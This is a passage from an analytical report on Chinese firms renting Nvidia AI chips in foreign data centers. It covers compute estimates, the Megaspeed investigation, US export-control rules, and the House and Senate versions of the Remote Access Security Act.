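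Renting also has some advantages for the tenant. Tencent's first contract costs about 1.5 times what Datasection paid for the servers, but it also covers the building, electricity and maintenance, and Tencent isn't left with three-year-old chips at the end. Analysts at Bernstein Research, cited by ServerNews, thought Chinese technology groups might prefer foreign clouds even when they could buy Nvidia's H200 for use in China. A host like Indosat can presumably also get support from Nvidia, unlike a buyer of smuggled servers.

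The host can observe more than anybody could if the same chips were in China. It knows how many are running, how much electricity they draw, and how much data enters and leaves. If thousands of chips work at full load for weeks while constantly exchanging data, the tenant is probably training a large model. But the pattern would be the same whether the model was for drug discovery or weapons research. To learn more, the host would have to look at the tenant's programs and data. Cloud companies promise their customers not to do this, and the tenant may encrypt both.

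An intermediary further reduces what the host knows, because the host may have to rely on someone else's word about who is using its chips. Datasection contracts with its customer only through NowNaw, whose role ServerNews describes as protecting data. Intermediaries can also have ordinary commercial uses, such as handling payments and support.

### What 15,000 chips could train

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. A B200 can perform up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the calculation below assumes they reach 40 percent of that peak. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.

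15,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest totals published at the time. Tencent would need about 14 months to perform that many operations with 15,000 chips. The best American models of 2026 may have taken considerably more, but their developers seldom disclose the figures.

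The rental looks very large compared with the computation used to train older or more economical models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which the 15,000 chips could perform in 18 days. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which they could perform in under three days. The V3 figure is based on the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses at each step) for every piece of training text.

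The calculation's weakest assumption is that Tencent can use all the chips together. Osaka and Sydney are nearly 8,000 kilometers apart, and a training run split between them would lose a lot of time to communication. In 90 days, the 5,000 chips planned for Osaka could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations on their own, and the 10,000 in Sydney about 7 × 10²⁵. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek largely did, could nearly double these totals. Tencent may also use many of the chips to run finished models or smaller experiments.

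On the same assumptions, INF Tech's 2,304 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. In about four months, a startup could thus train a model with as much computing as GPT-4 used, without having to buy the hardware, which cost $100 million.

### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Rental contracts are private and tenants often use intermediaries, so any total is rough. Adding up the reported deals gives a minimum:

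- Tencent's 15,000 chips in Osaka and Sydney
- INF Tech's 2,304 in Jakarta
- about 2,400 in the Malaysian data center to which the engineers carried their data
- about 1,600 in 200 Malaysian servers that a Beijing technology firm leased in early 2025, after the data center had first set them aside for an American cloud company
- about 2,400 in Brisbane

The deals total about 24,000 chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so together the chips have roughly the computing power of 45,000 H100s. These figures assume eight chips per server where the reports give only the number of servers, and they count the unidentified chips in Malaysia as H100s. The deals span two years, so some of the older leases may have ended. Some of the Sydney chips may have come online late or not at all.

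The real total is probably much higher, because this count includes only deals that journalists discovered. It leaves out Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which allegedly train models in Southeast Asia to avoid the restrictions. Tom's Hardware also reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, was apparently trying to rent capacity in Europe in 2026.

Trade figures suggest how much more capacity Chinese companies could be renting. Huang and Lin report that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Datasection paid about $54,000 per chip for complete B200 servers. At that price, $3.4 billion would buy about 62,000 chips. If Chinese tenants rented a quarter of them, those two months of imports would have added as much capacity as the Datasection deal. Nobody outside the industry knows the true share,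 and the imports also included other processors and hardware for Western cloud companies.

Electricity sets a very loose upper limit on how many chips Chinese companies could rent abroad. The property company Jones Lang LaSalle estimated in 2025 that data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of capacity. An eight-chip B200 server needs about 20 kilowatts with cooling, so those data centers could have powered about 800,000 such chips if they had run nothing else. Much of that capacity runs websites, banks and company software. The estimate also excludes Japan, Australia and the Middle East, and operators have built a great deal since. Overall, Chinese companies seem to rent at least tens of thousands of advanced chips abroad. A figure above 100,000 is plausible, but none of this evidence can confirm it.

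## Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company

That estimate leaves out the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed International, a cloud company registered in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That would buy roughly 70,000 to 120,000 chips at the prices assumed earlier for the Bangkok company's purchases, $300,000 to $540,000 for an eight-chip server. The other reported rentals total about 24,000 chips.

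Megaspeed's critics say that it rented chips to Chinese companies, that some of its servers went on to China, and that its owners disguised a Chinese company as a Singaporean one. Renting chips to Chinese companies was mostly lawful until November 2026, but diverting servers to China was always illegal. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, the headquarters test required its suppliers to get licenses even for servers that never left Malaysia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and US authorities had announced no charges against it by late November 2026.

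### From a game company's subsidiary to Nvidia's partner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, a Singapore offshoot of the Shenzhen gaming company 7Road. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes 7Road as backed by Chinese state investors. In March 2023 the offshoot changed its name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director that month and is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, became the new owner.

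Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation in 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Joining Nvidia's cloud partner program gave the company priority access to the newest chips, GZERO Media reports. Four days left Nvidia very little time to check Megaspeed's owners and data centers, and the company had no record as a cloud operator to review, since it reported no revenue for 2023.

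Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' reading of the company's filings, carried in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). It had $294 million in revenue that year and lost $20 million. Yet it spent only $844,555 on investing activities, where a cloud company would normally record server purchases. The servers may appear in the accounts of its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, or someone else may have paid for them.

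According to Benzinga, the investment firm Culper Research alleges that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed through shell companies, and that $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits" from unnamed sources accounts for almost all the growth in Megaspeed's assets. Culper is a short seller, which means it makes money if the shares of the companies it criticizes fall, so its claim about Alibaba needs support from elsewhere. The growth in assets, at least, matches the filings that Reuters read.

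### The data centers

Megaspeed operates data centers in Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Thairath Online, and has a subsidiary in Thailand. In Malaysia, Speedmatrix rents space in several buildings. One landlord, a data-center company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-center capacity seemed to justify, according to Tom's Hardware. On the assumptions used in the electricity calculation for the Bangkok company, $4.6 billion of servers would need about 170 to 220 megawatts, including cooling. That is around a tenth of the total data-center capacity that Jones Lang LaSalle counted in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in 2025. The power needed would be lower if much of the money went on networking equipment, which uses less power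 per dollar.

American staff visiting Sedenak Tech Park, a data-center site in Malaysia, found Nvidia products that Megaspeed had ordered still in their boxes, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The boxed servers had not gone to China by the day of the visit, but Megaspeed was not renting them out either. The park was still under construction, so Megaspeed may have been waiting for a building, or it may have been holding the servers for someone else.

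In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a picture of its largest data center, which it said was in a "specific area" of an unnamed country. The picture was a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project, which is in Shanghai. Megaspeed's marketers could have borrowed an impressive image from a business partner, but the company has not answered Bloomberg's repeated questions about the project.

### Did Megaspeed rent chips to Chinese companies?

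Alibaba almost certainly did business with Megaspeed. GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed named Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners". The US government has since put both Megaspeed and Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiaries, on the Entity List, and The Straits Times reports that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. This gives Culper's allegation some independent support, although the arrangement could be an ordinary lease. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell has also cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, but those reports may not concern Megaspeed's chips.

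Megaspeed's 2024 revenue of $294 million is large enough to have come from a real rental business. At about $3 per chip per hour, the price implied by Datasection's contracts, it would pay for roughly 11,000 chips running all year. That is far fewer than the company imported, but many of its servers arrived later or would have been in use for only part of 2024. The total alone does not prove that the money was rent, because a company that resells servers also reports revenue.

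Legally, who paid for the servers matters more than who used them. If Alibaba's money bought them, the suppliers may have needed licenses under BIS's broad reading of its 2023 rule, even though Megaspeed kept the machines in Malaysia and only rented them out. A new cloud company without much capital may, however, reasonably ask a large customer to pay in advance. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. That reply does not address who financed the purchases.

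### Did its servers reach Shanghai?

Restricted servers reached the Yangtze River Delta Project. Bloomberg found them listed in documents that two Chinese companies had filed to borrow money against their equipment. Shanghai Shuoyao offered a bank collateral that included a GB300 NVL72 cabinet, which Gigabyte later traced to a Malaysian customer. Shanghai Kezhan listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips.

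Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. Indosat paid roughly $3 million for each of its cabinets in Jakarta, so one cabinet would not have covered the loan even at twice that price. The bank may have accepted other equipment as collateral, and the site may contain more restricted hardware than Bloomberg could identify.

The connection to Megaspeed is less direct. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Alice Huang has ties to several companies that invested in the project. Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road, acquired 16.7 percent of Kezhan in February 2024. NeXPower, a Tokyo company, owns the rest, and the Chinese business magazine Caixin reports that Alice Huang controls NeXPower.

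Kezhan also received an $11 million shipment in May 2025, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the frames of storage machines, but gave the product code for computing servers. The unit price was $264,108, which implies about 42 units. Greg Lui, the California dealer, allegedly paid about $281,000 each for servers with H100 chips, so the price fits a restricted server far better than an empty frame. The published details do not identify the sender.

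Bloomberg says, fairly, that it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. People and companies close to Megaspeed had restricted servers in Shanghai, and some of the goods came through Malaysia, where Megaspeed was a very large importer. But nobody has published a serial number that appears both in Megaspeed's purchase records and in Shanghai. The GB300 cabinet is especially weak evidence of a connection, because Gigabyte delivered it to Malaysia in late 2025, after the date when Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed. Another buyer or a Megaspeed affiliate that Nvidia failed to recognize may have ordered it.

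### Was its ownership arranged to avoid the headquarters test?

The timing of Megaspeed's change in ownership looks suspicious. BIS announced the headquarters test in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. Swiftdata was incorporated the same October and owned all of Megaspeed by the end of November. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, when Alice Huang's registered term as managing director ended.

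She seems to have remained in charge. Singapore's home affairs ministry says she was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when its investigation began in February 2025. US agents interviewed her as chief executive that June. The company says she officially left on 30 August 2025. So for well over a year, anyone relying on the register of directors would have been wrong about who ran Megaspeed.

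But 7Road gave up the company in March 2023, seven months before BIS announced the test, so the first transfer could hardly have been a response to it unless the owners guessed what was coming. They may also have had a broader commercial reason. Reuters reports that Chinese companies move to Singapore to reduce the risks from tension between China and the United States, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". A company might do this to reassure banks and customers as well as chip suppliers.

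A Chinese manager or shareholder also does not automatically bring a Singapore company under the test. To show that Megaspeed failed the test, investigators would have to find a parent company in China above Swiftdata, or show that the Singapore office was a shell and that Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, says only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nobody has published a document showing why the owners chose Swiftdata, so intent remains the least supported of the three allegations.

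### Telling a cloud company from a front

An honest cloud company and a front for diverting servers to China would look much the same to Nvidia when they placed an order. Each would be a new company buying thousands of servers for rented buildings in Malaysia, and might have Chinese customers who paid in advance. The front might also rent out some of its servers, because a working data center would help hide the diversion of the rest. Megaspeed's real rental business is therefore weak evidence that none of its servers went to China.

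Nvidia responded mainly by counting Megaspeed's chips. Jensen Huang claimed to have counted every one, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Warren called the claim a lie, citing the reports from Shanghai. Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. If Nvidia did find every chip, it had good evidence that Megaspeed had not yet sent any away. But an owner can move a server soon after a count, and the Super Micro case shows why inspectors have to switch the machines on.

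An inspector also can't learn from a count who uses the chips or who paid for them. To find out, Nvidia would have needed Megaspeed's rental contracts and bank records. It would have needed electricity bills to check whether the servers were running, and repeated readings of the chips' own serial numbers to check whether the chips stayed in place. An outsider can get none of these without the company's cooperation.

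Malaysia's trade ministry says it has never given Speedmatrix a permit to export AI chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Malaysian customs officers are now checking whether the company re-exported any. If it shipped American AI chips abroad after Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025, it broke Malaysian law. The lack of a permit is not evidence about earlier shipments, including the one that reached Kezhan in May 2025, because Malaysia did not yet require one.

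### The investigations and Nvidia's ban

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes this chronology from a joint statement by the two departments. The statement did not give Nvidia's reasons for the ban.

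Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, decided to stop selling to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang testified that he learned of the decision only "sometime later", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia may have banned Megaspeed as a precaution without having found any diversion, which would be consistent with Huang's statement five months later that there was none. But investors who heard that statement would have wanted to know that Nvidia had stopped supplying its largest customer in the region.

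In December 2026, Jensen Huang testified about Megaspeed under oath before the Senate Banking Committee. Nvidia's board had just reinstated him as chief executive after a scandal over his relationship with Alice Huang. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he said, adding that Nvidia would continue to investigate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). His denial covers only what he believed, but the EAR defines knowledge more broadly. It also leaves open whether Nvidia knew who was renting the chips. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, after questioning Teter in private, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker.

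Singapore began its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. Its police and prosecutors concluded they had too little evidence against Alice Huang, partly because they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

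Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. In November 2026, it hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips and review its compliance. A complete inventory matched to Nvidia's sales records would largely settle whether servers are missing, if someone independent of Megaspeed could verify it.

### What the Entity List designation does

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. It also listed Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, the Thai subsidiary and Alibaba's Apex. To list a company, BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens American interests, a standard quoted from an earlier listing (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A criminal court would require far stronger proof, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed diverted anything.

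BIS reviews license applications to supply the seven companies under a presumption of denial. Megaspeed's suppliers had already needed licenses since 19 November to send advanced chips to the countries where it operates. The listing makes refusal more likely and extends the license requirement to ordinary items such as spare parts. Megaspeed keeps its existing servers but may find them harder to repair.

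Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, thinks the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed's chip purchases. BIS did not give the companies a "Footnote 4" designation, which brings additional foreign-made goods under US law, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the advanced computing foreign direct product rule already covers the restricted chips wherever they are made. McGuire's objection therefore seems wrong for the H100 and newer chips, but it is more plausible for weaker chips made abroad, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy without a license.

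The delay in listing Megaspeed is harder to defend, because Nvidia's private ban did not legally bind other suppliers. For 17 months, the government left them to decide whether to sell to a company under criminal investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department for not listing Megaspeed sooner, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The department had listed no companies since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the department was holding back more than 100 other listings while the administration tried to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. That may explain the delay, but investigators also sometimes prefer to leave a suspect unlisted while they collect evidence.

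## Rules and bills on cloud access before November 2026

Megaspeed's critics looked for diverted servers and a hidden Chinese parent company because renting chips to Chinese companies was mostly legal by itself. That legal position rests on advice from January 2009, more than 13 years before BIS first controlled AI chips. BIS gave the advice in a letter to a company that had asked how the EAR applied to selling computing power over the internet.

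### Why renting a computer was not exporting it

The EAR control commodities, software and technology (technical know-how). A cloud customer sends data to the provider, whose computers process it and return the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that this service was outside the EAR because the provider sends the customer none of the three. A provider would be exporting only if it also sent the customer controlled software or unpublished instructions for using the service.

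BIS also warned that Americans need a license for any service they know will directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even if the EAR does not otherwise cover the service. But the company had told BIS that a provider could not see what its customers ran, and BIS answered that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider could therefore comply while knowing very little about its customers, as long as it did not ignore obvious signs.

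BIS also reasoned that a foreign customer who downloads the results of a computation gets the main benefit, so it did not regard the provider as the exporter of those results unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent. In 2009 the results might have been a payroll or a weather simulation, but for an AI developer they are the weights of a trained model, which can be worth more than the servers that produced them.

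Another of BIS's answers concerned a license exception that let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS said this condition still applied if the new owner used the computers to provide a cloud service, unless the owner could not tell which machine a customer was using. So even in 2009, BIS thought it could restrict remote use through conditions on the hardware, and it returned to that idea in November 2026.

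An advisory opinion answers one company's questions based on the facts that company supplies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. BIS nevertheless used the same reasoning in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which DeButts (2014) lists in a law blog post. The last, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned online stores whose customers run a program on the seller's server and never download it. BIS said that these customers receive no export of software, even when they are foreign government agencies using certain restricted encryption programs on a server in the United States.

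### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity and owners of each foreign customer. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could then have restricted particular customers, or customers from particular countries. BIS based the proposal on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks, so it did not have to call the cloud service an export.

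The proposal would have replaced the 2009 advice on not asking about nationality with a duty to ask, but only for American companies and their resellers. It would not have covered Indosat, Datasection and Megaspeed, which are foreign companies renting out their own servers. A Chinese developer turned away in Virginia could have rented from a foreign host in Malaysia that had no such duty. The proposal also did not ban Chinese customers, so its main benefit would have been information about who was renting the servers.

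BIS had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a far more ambitious plan, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement according to the buyer's country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Japan, Australia, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without applying for a license. BIS kept its existing restrictions on China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. Buyers everywhere else, including Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and India, faced limits on quantity.

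The limits for this middle group are easier to compare as numbers of H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832.

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027, under ordinary licenses | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved data-center company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
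| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Buyers could use the yearly allowance only for direct sales, not for orders from a distributor. BIS reviewed license applications for larger orders with a presumption of approval until the country had used up its allocation, which BIS could double if the government promised to protect the chips. A data-center company that met BIS's security requirements could receive far more, and its purchases did not count against the country's total. Megaspeed's affiliates imported perhaps 70,000 to 120,000 chips, more than one country's ordinary allocation, though the chips did not all go to the same country.

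BIS set the limits so that approved companies would stay about a year behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. It also wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States or allied countries. An American company with BIS's worldwide approval had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. A company from one of the 18 allies with the same approval could put no more than 7 percent of its total in any one country outside the group.

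The rule also restricted rental, even in friendly countries. To buy chips without a license, a Japanese data-center company had to certify that, unless BIS agreed, it would not rent a company headquartered outside the allied group enough computing power to train a top model. BIS defined a top model as one trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

Datasection's reported deal with Tencent shows how hard this promise would have been to apply. Under the assumptions used earlier for Tencent's training capacity, the 15,000 chips in Osaka and Sydney would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 86 days if they could work together. The 5,000 in Osaka alone would need about 257 days. Whether Datasection had rented out "enough" would depend on how long Tencent used the chips to train a single model, and a host seldom knows that in advance.

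### Treating a trained model as an export

BIS also used the rule to control the export of models that tenants trained on rented chips. It created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models above the 10²⁶ threshold and required a license to export them. For models trained abroad, it extended the foreign direct product rule to treat the weights as a product of the chips used to train them. If a Chinese company trained a model above the threshold on H100s in Malaysia, the weights would be subject to US law, and sending them to China would require a license, which BIS would review with a presumption of denial.

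This addressed the weakness in the 2009 reasoning, but only for the largest models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about one-thirtieth of the threshold computation. BIS also exempted models whose weights the developer had published, and models less capable than the best published one. A Chinese developer could therefore train a huge model abroad, publish the weights and use them in China without breaking this rule. BIS reasoned that there was no point in stopping one company from exporting something anyone could download. In January 2025, it knew of no published model above the threshold.

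BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States that if they trained a top model for the American subsidiary of a company headquartered outside the allied group, they should ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. A cloud company that failed to ask could have "aided and abetted" an illegal export. Under the 2009 advice, providers had little responsibility for what customers did with the results. BIS imposed no new limits on people who only used a finished model through an app or programming interface.

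### The guidance of May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and had offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), but companies could disregard its new requirements.

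One of the three pieces of guidance BIS issued with the announcement covered training models for Chinese companies. A supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply if a cloud company that already had the chips switched to such work, or if an American helped with it. The restriction depended on the model's purpose, the fact a cloud company is least likely to know. A supplier that believed the customer was building a commercial product, such as a shopping assistant, did not need a license under this guidance.

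The second document listed warning signs of diversion, including the lack of electricity and cooling discussed in the case of the Bangkok buyer, and a customer's refusal to say where it would install the servers. BIS also advised sellers to check who owned a new customer and whether it had been founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. An honest new cloud company would raise the same suspicion, so the founding date is mainly a reason to ask more questions.

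In the third, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export law, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology without permission. The warning was meant to deter companies outside China from using the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, later told the House that Trump's repeal had left "no clear or consistent safeguards" against remote access. That was slightly overstated, because the weapons restrictions and the headquarters test for hardware still applied. But no rule limited how much computing power a Chinese company could rent for ordinary commercial work.

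### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

BIS gets most of its power over civilian goods from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list and let BIS require licenses for it and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

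Supporters of the bill disagree about how much power BIS already has. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group that favors tough controls on China, says BIS has no authority to require a license when Chinese companies train models on rented chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. But in November 2026, BIS issued its own rule without waiting for Congress.

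The bill would not itself prohibit any rental. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that BIS would still have to choose the countries, chips and uses to control. FDD Action's claim that foreign adversaries could "no longer reach" American chips under the bill is therefore premature. The group also wants cloud companies to check their customers, but neither the House nor the Senate text requires this. BIS would have to add that requirement by regulation.

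The House had passed an earlier version in the previous Congress, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. On 12 January 2026 the House passed it by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The fast procedure the House used requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and the bill received about 94 percent. All four members who spoke in the debate supported the bill, so none of the 22 opponents explained their votes there.

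The House and Senate bills are quite different. The comparison below uses the House text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and the Senate text in the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
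| Connection | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services only |
| Risk the Commerce Secretary must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, seems to have confused which users the two bills cover. He told the House that the bill covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau. His description fits the Senate bill. The text before the House would also let BIS regulate customers from other countries, such as Germany or Brazil.

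The difference in how the two bills describe risk could matter in court. The House text would let the Secretary act on a plausible danger, while someone could argue that the Senate text requires the government to first show that a use has already demonstrated a serious risk. The Senate bill's examples include training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build or that evades human control, but the list is not exhaustive.

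### The dispute over what counts as a cloud service

The Senate bill covers only "Infrastructure as a Service", a category defined by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. In this category, the customer rents basic computing resources and installs its own programs. INF Tech's rental of 32 racks would probably qualify. The bill does not cover "Platform as a Service", in which the provider also runs much of the software and the customer may only have to upload data and choose settings. It also does not cover "Software as a Service", in which the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot or online accounting software.

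The think tank IAPS considers the Senate definition too narrow. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS points out that a company could train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform and fall outside the bill. This seems a serious gap, because a cloud company could add some software to its rental service and call it a platform. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition, especially those on which customers can train or run AI models, while still covering only items on the control list.

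The House bill, by contrast, covers access to software as well as hardware, over any network, which is so broad that it could let BIS decide which foreigners may use an American chatbot. IAPS mentions a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to the models, although it was unclear whether the letter covered people who only used them over the internet. A clear law might be better than improvised letters, but deciding who may use American software is a much larger decision than deciding whether Tencent may rent servers in Osaka.

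IAPS's intermediate option would cover the known rentals but not ordinary office software. It would still require careful drafting, because running a model for a customer can be nearly the same service as giving that customer access to a chatbot.

### Where the bill stands

Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June 2026, Lawler also tried to attach his bill to a larger one, apparently the annual defense bill, which Congress passes almost without fail. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* contains his text, which keeps the House's broad definition of remote access. Freshfields wrote in July that the bill had "a meaningful chance of becoming law", by itself or as part of the defense bill.

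The Senate had still not passed the bill by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to start again in both chambers.

The bill has affected the market anyway. Nvidia had spent months warning customers that it could expose both sides to legal action, ABP Live reports, citing CNBC. The change would be large for cloud companies. For nearly 20 years, they have built their compliance on the idea that computing power is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. JPMorgan expects that US authorities might have to make Asian cloud companies verify customers and obtain licenses, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

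### Does rental defeat the chip controls?

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued for the bill by saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." His argument is hard to rebut if the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, because a company that rents chips keeps the model it trains on them, and the reported rentals included chips that Chinese companies could not legally buy.

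The total scale of rental is much less certain. IAPS writes that remote access could increase China's supply of advanced AI computing by at least 60 percent in 2026, based on reports that Chinese companies might use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad. This implies that they have about 1.1 million by other means. The individual deals that journalists have described total about 45,000. Most of the 670,000 would remain unexplained even if Megaspeed had rented Chinese companies every chip it imported. IAPS takes the 670,000 figure from another publication and presents its result as conditional, so the figure is better read as a possible total than as a measurement.

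Supporters have weaker evidence that rental helps the Chinese military. In the House debate, Baumgartner spoke of surveillance, automated cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but did not connect any of them to a particular rental. INF Tech says it does no military research. Tencent and Alibaba are mainly commercial companies, although the Chinese state could use what they develop. The known deals therefore support the bill better as a way to preserve America's AI lead than as a response to proven military use.

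Amo also argued that China's and Russia's efforts to get around the controls prove the controls were working. The efforts do show that buyers want the chips and have trouble getting them normally, but not how much the controls slow anyone down. A company that can rent all the computing it needs may have lost little except convenience.

### Can a host watch a tenant and cut it off?

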